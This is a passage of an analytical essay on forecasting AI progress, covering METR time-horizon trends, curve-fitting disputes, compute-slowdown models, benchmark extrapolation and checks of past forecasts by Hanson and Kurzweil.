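Eliezer Yudkowsky described intelligence as a single line in essays in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom included a version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A mouse is far to the left and a chimpanzee is further along. The village idiot and Einstein, whom people tend to imagine at opposite ends, are almost in the same place because their brains are so similar. An AI might therefore take a long time to reach the village idiot and then overtake Einstein very soon afterwards.

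Moravec's estimates show the same pattern. A mouse is ten doublings below a human, while healthy adults' brains differ in size by less than one doubling. If the doubling time is constant, a machine would cross the whole human range in less than a tenth of the time it took to go from mouse level to human level.

If the unit is new theorems proved, a mouse and most people both score zero, and a leading mathematician is far ahead of them. The short distance between the village idiot and Einstein therefore comes from measuring brains instead of achievements, though both measures are reasonable.

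AI has improved about as fast as Yudkowsky and Bostrom would expect in mathematics, but much more slowly in chess. Language models went from school exercises to research problems within a few years. The chess program Mac Hack played in tournaments as a weak amateur in 1967, and Deep Blue beat the world champion thirty years later.

The order in which machines gained their abilities is harder to reconcile with a single line, because they learned to do research mathematics before anyone had shown that they could do everything a mouse does. Yudkowsky and Bostrom could reply that the line represents general intelligence, and that no current system is general enough to be placed on it. The line may then still be right about a future AI, but forecasters can't place today's systems on it, so they can't count how many doublings remain.

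### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI research for decades because he thought its early successes were not steps towards human intelligence. He called the opposite belief the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly criticises the assumption that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, which leads people to describe systems such as Deep Blue as first steps towards general intelligence.

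This objection applies directly to the argument from exponential growth, because counting doublings from insect to human assumes that more of the same kind of progress is enough to reach human level. A monkey that climbed twice as high each year would soon reach the top of the tree, and no one could have predicted that limit from its earlier climbs.

Research mathematics counts against the strongest form of the objection. Earlier language models could write fluent text but made mistakes in simple arithmetic, and a critic could fairly have applied the objection to them. Developers then reached research problems largely by extending the same approach with more computation and further training, so in that case early success was a step towards something much harder.

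Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, however. Computers can check many answers and proofs automatically, which gives developers plenty of reliable feedback for training. Everyday physical tasks provide less feedback of this kind, and the slower progress in *CogGym* suggests that success in mathematics doesn't carry over fully to common sense. Dreyfus and Mitchell are right that forecasters have to justify extrapolating from one ability to another. But their argument doesn't show that such extrapolation will fail, and they give no way to recognise a successful first step in advance.

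### Comparing one task at a time

People can still compare a machine with an animal on a task, as long as they rule out misleading explanations for the result. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, by Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, gives examples of how to do this from the study of animals.

A test can make its subject look less able than it is. Dogs did badly in early experiments on object permanence, in which an experimenter hid a reward in a container and then moved the container. Later work found that the dogs had followed the container instead of the reward, and other tests suggest that dogs understand that hidden objects still exist. Language models had a similar problem with long sums because they process text in chunks of several characters, and these chunks often split numbers in unhelpful places. When researchers grouped the digits from right to left, the models'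 arithmetic improved greatly.

Observers can just as easily overestimate the abilities behind a behaviour. In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, until investigators found that he was responding to unconscious cues from his owner. Programs that recognise objects in photographs can match or exceed people's accuracy, but they may fail on images with changes too slight for people to see. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that these programs rely mostly on superficial features such as texture. A program that matches a bee's score on ordinary images might therefore do much worse than the bee on altered ones.

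A careful comparison of this kind can also give a distance in meaningful units, which the animal scale lacks. The improved Animal-AI arena includes a copy of the chamber in which psychologists teach rats to press a lever for food. Voudouris and colleagues gave their learning agents two million steps of practice. Dreamer-v3 learned to press the button and collect the food, and it did better when it started on easier versions of the task. PPO never learned to press the button without starting on those easier versions.

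Suppose a rat learns to press a lever in 50 attempts and a program needs 50,000. The program needs 1,000 times as many attempts, a gap of about ten doublings. If new programs need half as many attempts every year, they will match the rat in about ten years. "Half as many attempts" has a definite meaning here, and anyone can check each year whether the number is still halving.

A forecast like this covers only lever-pressing. The same program might already be better than a rat at finding its way through a maze and very bad at escaping from a cat, and each of those abilities would need its own measurements and doubling time. With enough measurements, a forecaster could say which of a rat's abilities machines have matched and when they may match others. To combine the results into a single "rat level", the forecaster would have to decide how much each ability counts, and two people who agreed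 on every measurement could still choose different weights.

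## Measured trends in AI capability

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI capability by the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, where length is the time a skilled person takes. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. These time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and many AI forecasts now start from this trend.

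### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt. METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals to do it as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length. The set that METR began using in January 2026 has 228 tasks, the shortest of which take a person about a second.

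Each AI system attempts every task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person the time t, h is its 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the system completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is

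h × (1/4)^(1/β),

which is 15 minutes in this case. If β were ½, it would be less than four minutes, although the 50% horizon would still be an hour.

The last step is a linear regression of the logarithm of h on the systems' release dates. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than a person. The chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so someone who already knows the project would probably be faster.

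### The trend and its doubling time

The next table lists some of the leading systems. The first five values come from METR's January 2026 update, and the last two come from later measurements.

| System | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
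| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

In the January update, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and changed some of the old tasks. The doubling time depends on the tasks as well as on the years included in the regression.

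| Systems released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(METR didn't retest the systems from before 2023, so the first row uses their old results in both columns.)

Growth sped up after 2024 on both sets of tasks, but the new tasks made the acceleration look larger. They lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

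The choice of period matters more for a forecast. From 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon must double 3.8 times to reach a month of work, about 167 hours. That would happen in early 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, in mid-2027 at 131 days and in early 2028 at 196 days.

The evidence for short periods is also thin. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading systems' horizons rose from one hour to four during 2025, a range that contained only 14 of METR's original tasks. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, wrote in a METR note (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

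### The end of the task set

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its software had penalised steep curves, so the fitted curves were too flat. A flatter curve through a strong system's results falls to 50% success at a longer task length, so METR had overstated the time horizons of recent systems. The correction lowered those estimates by up to 20%.

METR (2026) then checked how much other reasonable choices would change the results. The result for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading system at the time, was especially sensitive to these choices because the system could already do most of the tasks.

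| Change to the data or method | Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Treat all tasks longer than 8 hours as 8 hours long | 10–11 hours |
| Allow for errors in task lengths (very rough) | about 8 hours |

The second row shortens the system's horizon even though it improves its results. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. The last row reflects uncertainty in the task lengths. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest, and only about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that look longest are also the most likely to be overestimated.

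The difference between 12 hours and 7.2 hours is only about three-quarters of a doubling, so it moves a forecast date by three months if the horizon doubles every four months.

A shortage of long tasks is a more serious problem. None of the 228 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. METR's progress report for February 2026 described the set as nearly saturated, and when METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. After that, METR could still use the set to show that a system was very good, but not to measure how fast the horizon was growing. The Internet host survey had a similar problem when it ran short of addresses.

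METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports new results that include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. An increase from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September, when OpenAI released Astra, implies a doubling time of about four months. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

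### The same progress in minutes and in points

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many AI tests into one score, using the statistics that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. The best score has risen at a roughly constant rate since 2024, about 14 points a year by Epoch's September 2026 estimate. The trend therefore looks linear on a chart, unlike the trend in time horizons, which looks exponential.

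A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose that a system's chance of completing a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty, and that it succeeds half the time when the two are equal. Suppose also that each doubling of a task's length adds b points of difficulty. A system with ability A then has a time horizon of

h = 2^(A/b),

in units of a task with zero difficulty. If A rises by the same number of points every year, h multiplies by the same factor every year.

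Epoch gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Over the same period, the time horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings, or one for every 4.1 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 167. At the same rate, its extra 17 points should give it a horizon of about 63 hours, not far from the working week that Faisal reports.

A linear extrapolation of the index and an exponential extrapolation of the time horizon are therefore nearly the same forecast. As with the rescaled animal levels earlier, it would be a mistake to call one cautious and the other bold. It would also be a mistake to calculate percentage growth from the index, because the zero of its scale is arbitrary. A 14-point rise from 150 is 9%, but if 1,000 were added to every score, the same rise would be about 1%.

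The time horizon is easy to understand because it is expressed in hours of human work, but equal multiples of it aren't equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. METR had assumed that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of task length. The reanalysis allowed for a curve instead, and found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

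Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did on all twelve measures they tried. Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. They noticed that the logarithms of METR's published horizons correlate almost perfectly with the systems' estimated abilities. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of ability than of the task lengths on its axis.

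Forecasts of the task-length horizon depend on how much more ability longer tasks require. In the simple model, the horizon's doubling time is b, the extra ability needed for each doubling of task length, divided by the yearly gain in ability. If ability rises by 10 points a year and each doubling requires 5 more points, the horizon doubles every six months. If tasks longer than a week require only 1 more point per doubling, the horizon will double every five weeks beyond that point, with no change in the pace of AI research. If they require 20, it will double every two years. Nobody knows yet which figure is closer to the truth, because hardly anyone has tested AI systems on tasks that long.

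### An S-curve with a ceiling of three and a half hours

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fit an S-curve as well as they fit an exponential. They took the 15 systems that had led the field between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve to their time horizons by release date. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared, whereas METR had reported that the inflection point of such a curve would lie far in the future.

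Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measured errors. Ge and colleagues chose the curve with the smallest average squared error in minutes, while METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. On METR's old task set, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes. A curve that misses both by 20% is off by about 1 minute for GPT-4 and 35 minutes for the newer system. Squaring these errors gives about 1.2 and 1,200, so the newer system's error counts about a thousand times as much, whereas the two errors are the same size on a logarithmic scale.

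A curve fitted to horizons in minutes can therefore be very wrong about older systems while adding little to the total error. An S-curve with this inflection point that passes through the 173-minute value gives GPT-4 a horizon of a few seconds. That is too low by a factor of almost a hundred, but it adds no more to the total error than missing the 173-minute value by 3%.

Giving recent systems more weight is reasonable when the question is whether growth has recently slowed, and these data showed some sign of a slowdown. From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, the horizon on the old tasks rose from 94 minutes to 173, a doubling time of about eight months. But that result rests on very few systems. Claude Opus 4.5 came out within days of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. Ending the series with Opus 4.5 instead shortens the doubling time to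 four and a half months. METR had published the Opus 4.5 measurement in December, but Ge and colleagues didn't include it.

Their paper gives no figure for the ceiling, but it is easy to work out, because a logistic curve stands at half its ceiling at the inflection point. The date of 6 June falls between the releases of o3, at 94 minutes, and Grok 4, which came out in July with 109. A straight line between them gives 103 minutes in early June. The ceiling is then about

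2 × 103 = 206 minutes,

or three and a half hours. Opus 4.5 was already above that, although its wide range of uncertainty, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, included it.

Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, 3.5 times the ceiling, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, or at least 4.7 times the ceiling. METR measured both on its new tasks, which tend to give recent systems longer horizons. The largest increase METR reported from switching to the new tasks was 55%, for GPT-5. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives 5.3 hours, still well below the 7.2 hours that Opus 4.6 gets on private tasks alone.

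Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, which they took more seriously as an explanation. It treats a system's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for "reasoning", which developers added from September 2024 by training systems to work through a problem step by step before answering. When the first curve levels off, the second keeps the product growing, much as in the stacked S-curves described earlier. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Progress would then level off unless researchers made another breakthrough of similar size.

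The second model stays close to METR's seven-month trend until July 2026, when the trend implies a horizon of about six hours. Opus 4.6 already had a horizon twice as long in February, and by November METR was reporting a horizon of a working week. The second model's estimates were therefore also too low, although METR's change of tasks again makes the comparison inexact.

Ge and colleagues claim less than their paper's title suggests. They write that data alone can't rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau, and that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. They acknowledge that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and that comparing squared errors in minutes is unfair to METR's line, which was fitted to minimise a different quantity. They are right that forecasters can't settle the matter by fitting curves. METR's reason for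 calling the logistic curve a poor fit is that growth hasn't slowed, which is also true early in an S-curve.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander replies that the next system METR measured was far above the curve. He argues that anyone who expects AI progress to stop at a particular level should either model what drives it, including data centres and algorithms, or treat that progress as a black box and fall back on Lindy's law. Ge and colleagues do offer a mechanism, but their prediction depends on how often breakthroughs like reasoning occur, which they don't estimate.

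### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did model what drives the trend. They reason as follows:

1. A system's time horizon depends on the effective compute used to train it.
2. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so in the long run the efficiency of algorithms grows at a rate proportional to the growth of computation used for experiments.
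3. From 2019 to 2025, computation and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates. For this to happen, each doubling of effective compute must multiply the horizon by the same factor.

It follows that

growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of computation,

where c is a constant. If computation goes from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, its growth rate halves, and a horizon that used to double every seven months doubles every fourteen.

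Whitfill and colleagues tested the third step on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but were trained in almost the same way, so comparing them isolates the effect of computation. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with computation in nearly a straight line, which levelled off slightly at the top. Ten times as much computation made the horizon almost three times as long. The researchers consider the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it covers only two families.

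One forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which the growth of computation slows from about 2028. Under this forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend would suggest. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining growth happens after the slowdown. If returns to computation diminish, as the levelling-off might suggest, the delays would be even longer.

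Part of this forecast came true early. At a doubling time of seven months, horizons would have reached one working week around the end of 2027, but METR reported a horizon of that length in November 2026. Growth in computation hadn't sped up to match. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January 2026 update, notes that horizons were growing about tenfold a year after 2024, while computation had historically grown three- to fourfold a year. It suggests that the difference came from reinforcement learning, which used little computation at first, so developers could expand it quickly. The post predicted that growth would return to the slower trend in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of the computation and developers could no longer expand it so fast. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November suggests that growth hadn't yet slowed.

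Whitfill and colleagues also assumed that only computation limits improvements in algorithms, which rules out AI systems speeding up the research. They found that if the number of human researchers matters too, halving the growth of computation would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's systems were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of tests, they were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computation wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI systems helping with the research,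 though it considered that share very uncertain.

If an index like this gains points twice as fast, the equivalent time horizon doubles in half the time, so growth is faster than exponential. Outsiders can't check the finding properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the result but notes that someone looking only at publicly released systems could argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos.

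### Work that is hard to check

A computer could check the answers to all of METR's original tasks, as it can in much of mathematics. METR may therefore have measured AI systems on the kind of work where they improve fastest.

METR tested this in the November update with tasks that require judgement, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. In one, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another, the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap at one moment, so METR will have to give the same tasks to later systems to see whether it is closing.

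In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with internal OpenAI data on real research work. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have by extrapolating METR's chart. He concludes that the chart exaggerates both what AI can do and how fast it is improving.

The data are valuable because they come from real work, but they cover only four months. The tasks may also have changed over that time. People tend to give a system harder work as they learn what it can do, so its success rate can stay the same while its ability grows. A fixed set of tasks avoids this problem but leaves out much of what makes real work difficult. METR's follow-up studies found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.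 The doubling time of 3.6 months is therefore best read as applying to well-defined technical tasks.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

AI systems initially score close to zero on some tests. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives an AI system unfamiliar game-like puzzles without instructions and measures how efficiently it learns to solve them. People can solve all of the puzzles, but the best AI system scored 0.5% at the test's release. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in late July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September, less than six months after the release.

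News reports often gave Astra's score as 99.9%, but Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that Astra achieved this with additional OpenAI software that other developers couldn't use. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, so that figure is fairer to compare with the earlier scores.

In March, a forecaster had only one score, which was not enough to show a trend. By late July there were two, about four months apart, and the forecast for September depended on the curve the forecaster drew through them.

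| Assumption about growth after July | Forecast for early September |
| --- | --- |
| Same gain in percentage points per day | about 40% |
| Same multiplication per day | over 100% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | about 65% |
| Actual score | 62.7% |

The linear forecast was too low, and the exponential one was impossible. The S-curve came close because its ceiling was known in advance, whereas Ge and colleagues had no known ceiling for time horizons. Two scores are too few to establish that the curve was right, so the close match may be luck.

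ARC-AGI-3 is also an extreme case, and other tests may stay near zero for years. The score of 0.5% gave too little information to tell a difficult obstacle from one that developers were about to overcome. A high score also has limits because, as the foundation cautions, closed puzzles with fixed rules don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), written for Epoch, Ege Erdil accepts that extrapolation works well for tasks AI systems can already do at some minimal level. He thinks it misleads forecasters most about tasks AI can't do at all, because there is no trend to extend, and people then assume that future AI will be a better version of what they have now.

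Erdil gives several examples. In 2013 Frey and Osborne argued that computers could take over a task only if a programmer could write down rules for it, but systems that learn from data proved them wrong over the next decade. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do. It left out programming, mathematics and answering questions about a text, all of which were among AI's main uses by 2025.

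He finds the same mistake in an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, published in 2024, that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. It starts from a finding that language models could affect 20% of tasks in the US economy, measured by wages, and that automation would pay for itself in 23% of those. Together these make up 4.6% of tasks. If costs on them fall by 15%, productivity on them rises by about 18%, and the gain for the economy is

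4.6% × 18% ≈ 0.8%,

close to Acemoglu's figure. Erdil considers this reasonable for language models that merely get better at what they already do. But the 20% stays fixed for ten years, so the estimate leaves out every task that AI learns to do in the meantime.

For such tasks, Erdil would start from the human brain, as Moravec and Cotra did. He assumes that running a brain-like system takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and training it takes 10²⁴ FLOP. He notes that developers already have this much computation, but they still lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. He guesses that finding one will take a total of between 10³⁰ FLOP, an upper limit on the computation already spent, and 10⁴⁵ FLOP, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. If each factor of ten in between is equally likely, and the total spent grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is 3 ÷ 15, or 20%. He halves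 this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but says the true probability should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The 20% figure depends almost entirely on the range. If the upper limit were 10⁶⁰, the same calculation would give 10%. Erdil's method avoids assuming that a low score means a capability is far off, but with no trend to use, it relies on a guess about how hard the search will be.

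His reasoning about which tasks AI will learn first is easier to test. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to make animals good at seeing and moving, but hardly any time to make people good at science. He therefore expected AI to catch up with people sooner in scientific reasoning than in physical skills, even though science seems harder to most people. He wrote this in March 2025, and AI systems' progress in research mathematics since then fits his prediction.

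## Surveys and forecasts checked against outcomes

Between 2012 and 2017, the economist Robin Hanson asked experienced AI researchers how far their subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance to human ability. Most answered 10% or less. At that pace, covering the remaining distance would take centuries. This projection is one of the clearest examples of linear extrapolation in AI forecasting. Enough time has passed to compare it, and some well-known exponential forecasts, with what happened.

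### Fractions of the way to human level

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson began with his own former field, guessing after a 2012 conference on probability methods that it had covered 5% to 10% of the distance in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. He then asked researchers he met at conferences and private events the same question. He asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well.

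The table gives some of the answers. The last column extends each one at a constant yearly rate.

| Subfield | Researcher, year | Share covered in 20 years | Human level on a straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analogical reasoning | Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Knowledge representation | Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 2192 |
| Language processing | Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Faltings, 2013 | over 100% | already passed |
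| Robotic grasping | Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | after 3990 |
| Language | Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 2196 |

If a field covers a share f of the distance in twenty years, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ f years. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied this to about fifteen of Hanson's answers and found a median of 372 years from 2020 to human-level AI. An answer of 5% given in 2012 produces exactly that figure:

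20 ÷ 0.05 − 20 − 8 = 372.

This treats human-level AI as arriving when the median subfield reaches human-level ability. Hanson (2015), in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, estimates that the average subfield will take two to four centuries to reach that level. He expects a broadly capable AI to take longer, because it probably needs human-level abilities in most subfields.

### If progress doubles

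The result changes completely if the share grows exponentially. Suppose a field has covered 10% after twenty years and its total progress doubles every five years. It then needs

5 × log₂(100 ÷ 10) ≈ 17 years

to cover the rest, compared with 180 on a straight line.

Researchers who give a date for human-level AI tend to put it thirty or forty years away, but the estimates of past progress that Hanson collected from researchers imply centuries. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggests several reasons for the difference. Researchers who have seen steady doubling may not call it acceleration. Hanson's sample was small, he asked in conversation, and the answers agreed with his own view. People also tend to be too optimistic when asked directly when a project will be finished.

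A larger survey of machine learning researchers in 2016 produced much shorter times by the same straight-line method, as AI Impacts reports.

| Time in the field | Responses | Median years from 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| Everyone | 107 | 36 |

The overall figure of 36 years matched the median date researchers gave when asked directly, so the conflict Grace described had disappeared. About two-thirds of respondents said progress was accelerating.

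Accelerating progress could explain why veterans' answers implied longer waits. Suppose a field has reached 10% of human level and doubles every five years. Someone who joined twenty years ago has seen it cover 9.4% of the distance that remained when they started, and extrapolating in a straight line gives 192 more years. Someone who joined five years ago has seen it cover 5.3%, which gives 90 more years. Both have observed the progress correctly, but if the doubling continues, the field will reach human level in about 17 years. AI Impacts also allows that newcomers may instead be overrating the progress they have seen.

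### Hanson's case for a straight line

Critics of the 372-year figure point to how fast the resources behind AI have grown. If the computing power available to researchers doubles every two years, it will grow by a factor of 10⁵⁶ in another 372 years. By Erdil's estimate, evolution produced human intelligence with at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP of computation. The critics conclude that researchers' estimates of progress can't keep rising in a straight line for that long. Their objection is weaker if a lack of ideas holds back progress in AI more than a lack of computing power does.

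In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also reject forecasts that AGI is centuries away. They prefer to count the major abilities AI gained over a decade in which its computation grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and ask how many it still needs. This is still a roughly linear extrapolation, but it uses the logarithm of computation instead of time.

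Besides the survey, Hanson bases his straight-line projection on the history of automation. He writes that computer prices have fallen dramatically for seventy years while machines have displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate. He infers that jobs differ greatly in the computing power needed to automate them and are spread quite evenly along that scale. For example, if each doubling of computing power makes another ten occupations automatable, and computing power doubles every two years, then five occupations are automated each year, however powerful computers become.

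He adds that automation spreads slowly even when the technology is ready. *Automation As Colonization Wave* (Hanson, 2019) compares this spread to settlers clearing land next to existing farms. A task becomes easier to automate once machines do the tasks around it, because its surroundings become more controlled and its inputs more standardised. Over twenty years of US data, the features that predicted automation hardly changed, but jobs shifted towards those features by about a third of a standard deviation. In a comment below the essay, Hanson accepts that the process can be uneven, as when settlers cross a mountain and find a valley.

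Hanson's view is that computers get smarter exponentially but affect the economy linearly. Econlib (2011) replies that a long S-curve can also look straight near the bottom. The steady record of automation therefore can't rule out a later acceleration. That record is also evidence about jobs, whereas Hanson's survey asked about abilities. A program could reach human level at a task years before employers reorganise their work around it.

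In 2015 he reported a bet at twelve-to-one odds that labour's share of US income would not fall below 40% by 2025. The share stayed above 50%, so he was right, though he only needed nothing drastic to happen within ten years.

Hanson also doubts the dates that researchers give directly. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he points out that researchers give different dates when asked a different question, such as when most people will lose their jobs. He also thinks that people are consistently overconfident about abstract and distant events. That is a good reason to distrust a date of 2060, but an estimate of what fraction of human-level language ability a field has achieved is almost as abstract.

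Linear extrapolation from the survey answers has predicted progress in language poorly. Cardie's answer implies that the field would have covered 33% of the distance from its 1993 starting point by 2026, and Kautz's implies 15% from 1996. Both figures look far too low, since language models now write fluently, translate and work on research mathematics. Robotic grasping is harder to judge, and slow progress there would be less surprising. The fairest check would be to ask the same researchers the same questions again, but nobody has done this.

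### Kurzweil's 86%

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains many predictions for 2009. Kurzweil counted 147 when he graded them himself in 2010.

| Grade | Predictions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entirely correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

The first two rows make up Kurzweil's claimed success rate of 86%. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited volunteers to assess the predictions for 2009 independently, and reported in 2013 that they had rated fewer than half as true or weakly true. When he repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, volunteers rated more than half as plainly false.

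Much of the difference comes from how generously the grader interprets each prediction. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He counts this as true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore music players as pins. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counts cameras and music players as portable computers. A reader in 1999 might well have understood these predictions differently.

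Other cases depend on what "common" means. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, and he defends this by citing image sensors with stacked layers. He also cites analysts who expected chips stacked with one newer method to make up 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. A grader thinking of ordinary processors and memory would have marked the prediction wrong.

Another difference is that Kurzweil graded a prediction as "essentially correct" if he thought it was only a few years from coming true, because his book gave predictions by decade. For a technology that doubles every year, allowing three extra years means allowing an eightfold error in the underlying quantity. That standard is lenient for a method whose main claimed advantage is accurate timing.

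A score of 86% would also show little skill if the predictions were easy, such as that computers would get smaller and cheaper. To measure Kurzweil's skill, a grader would need forecasts of the same events from other people in 1999, preferably including some who extrapolated linearly.

Kurzweil considers the exponential curves in his charts perhaps his most important predictions. They are easier to check than predictions made in words, such as those about jewellery, and not all of them have been accurate. In 2010 he wrote that the number of Internet nodes was doubling each year, but the host count, an imperfect measure, grew less than threefold between 2005 and 2012.

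### Testing the method on many technologies

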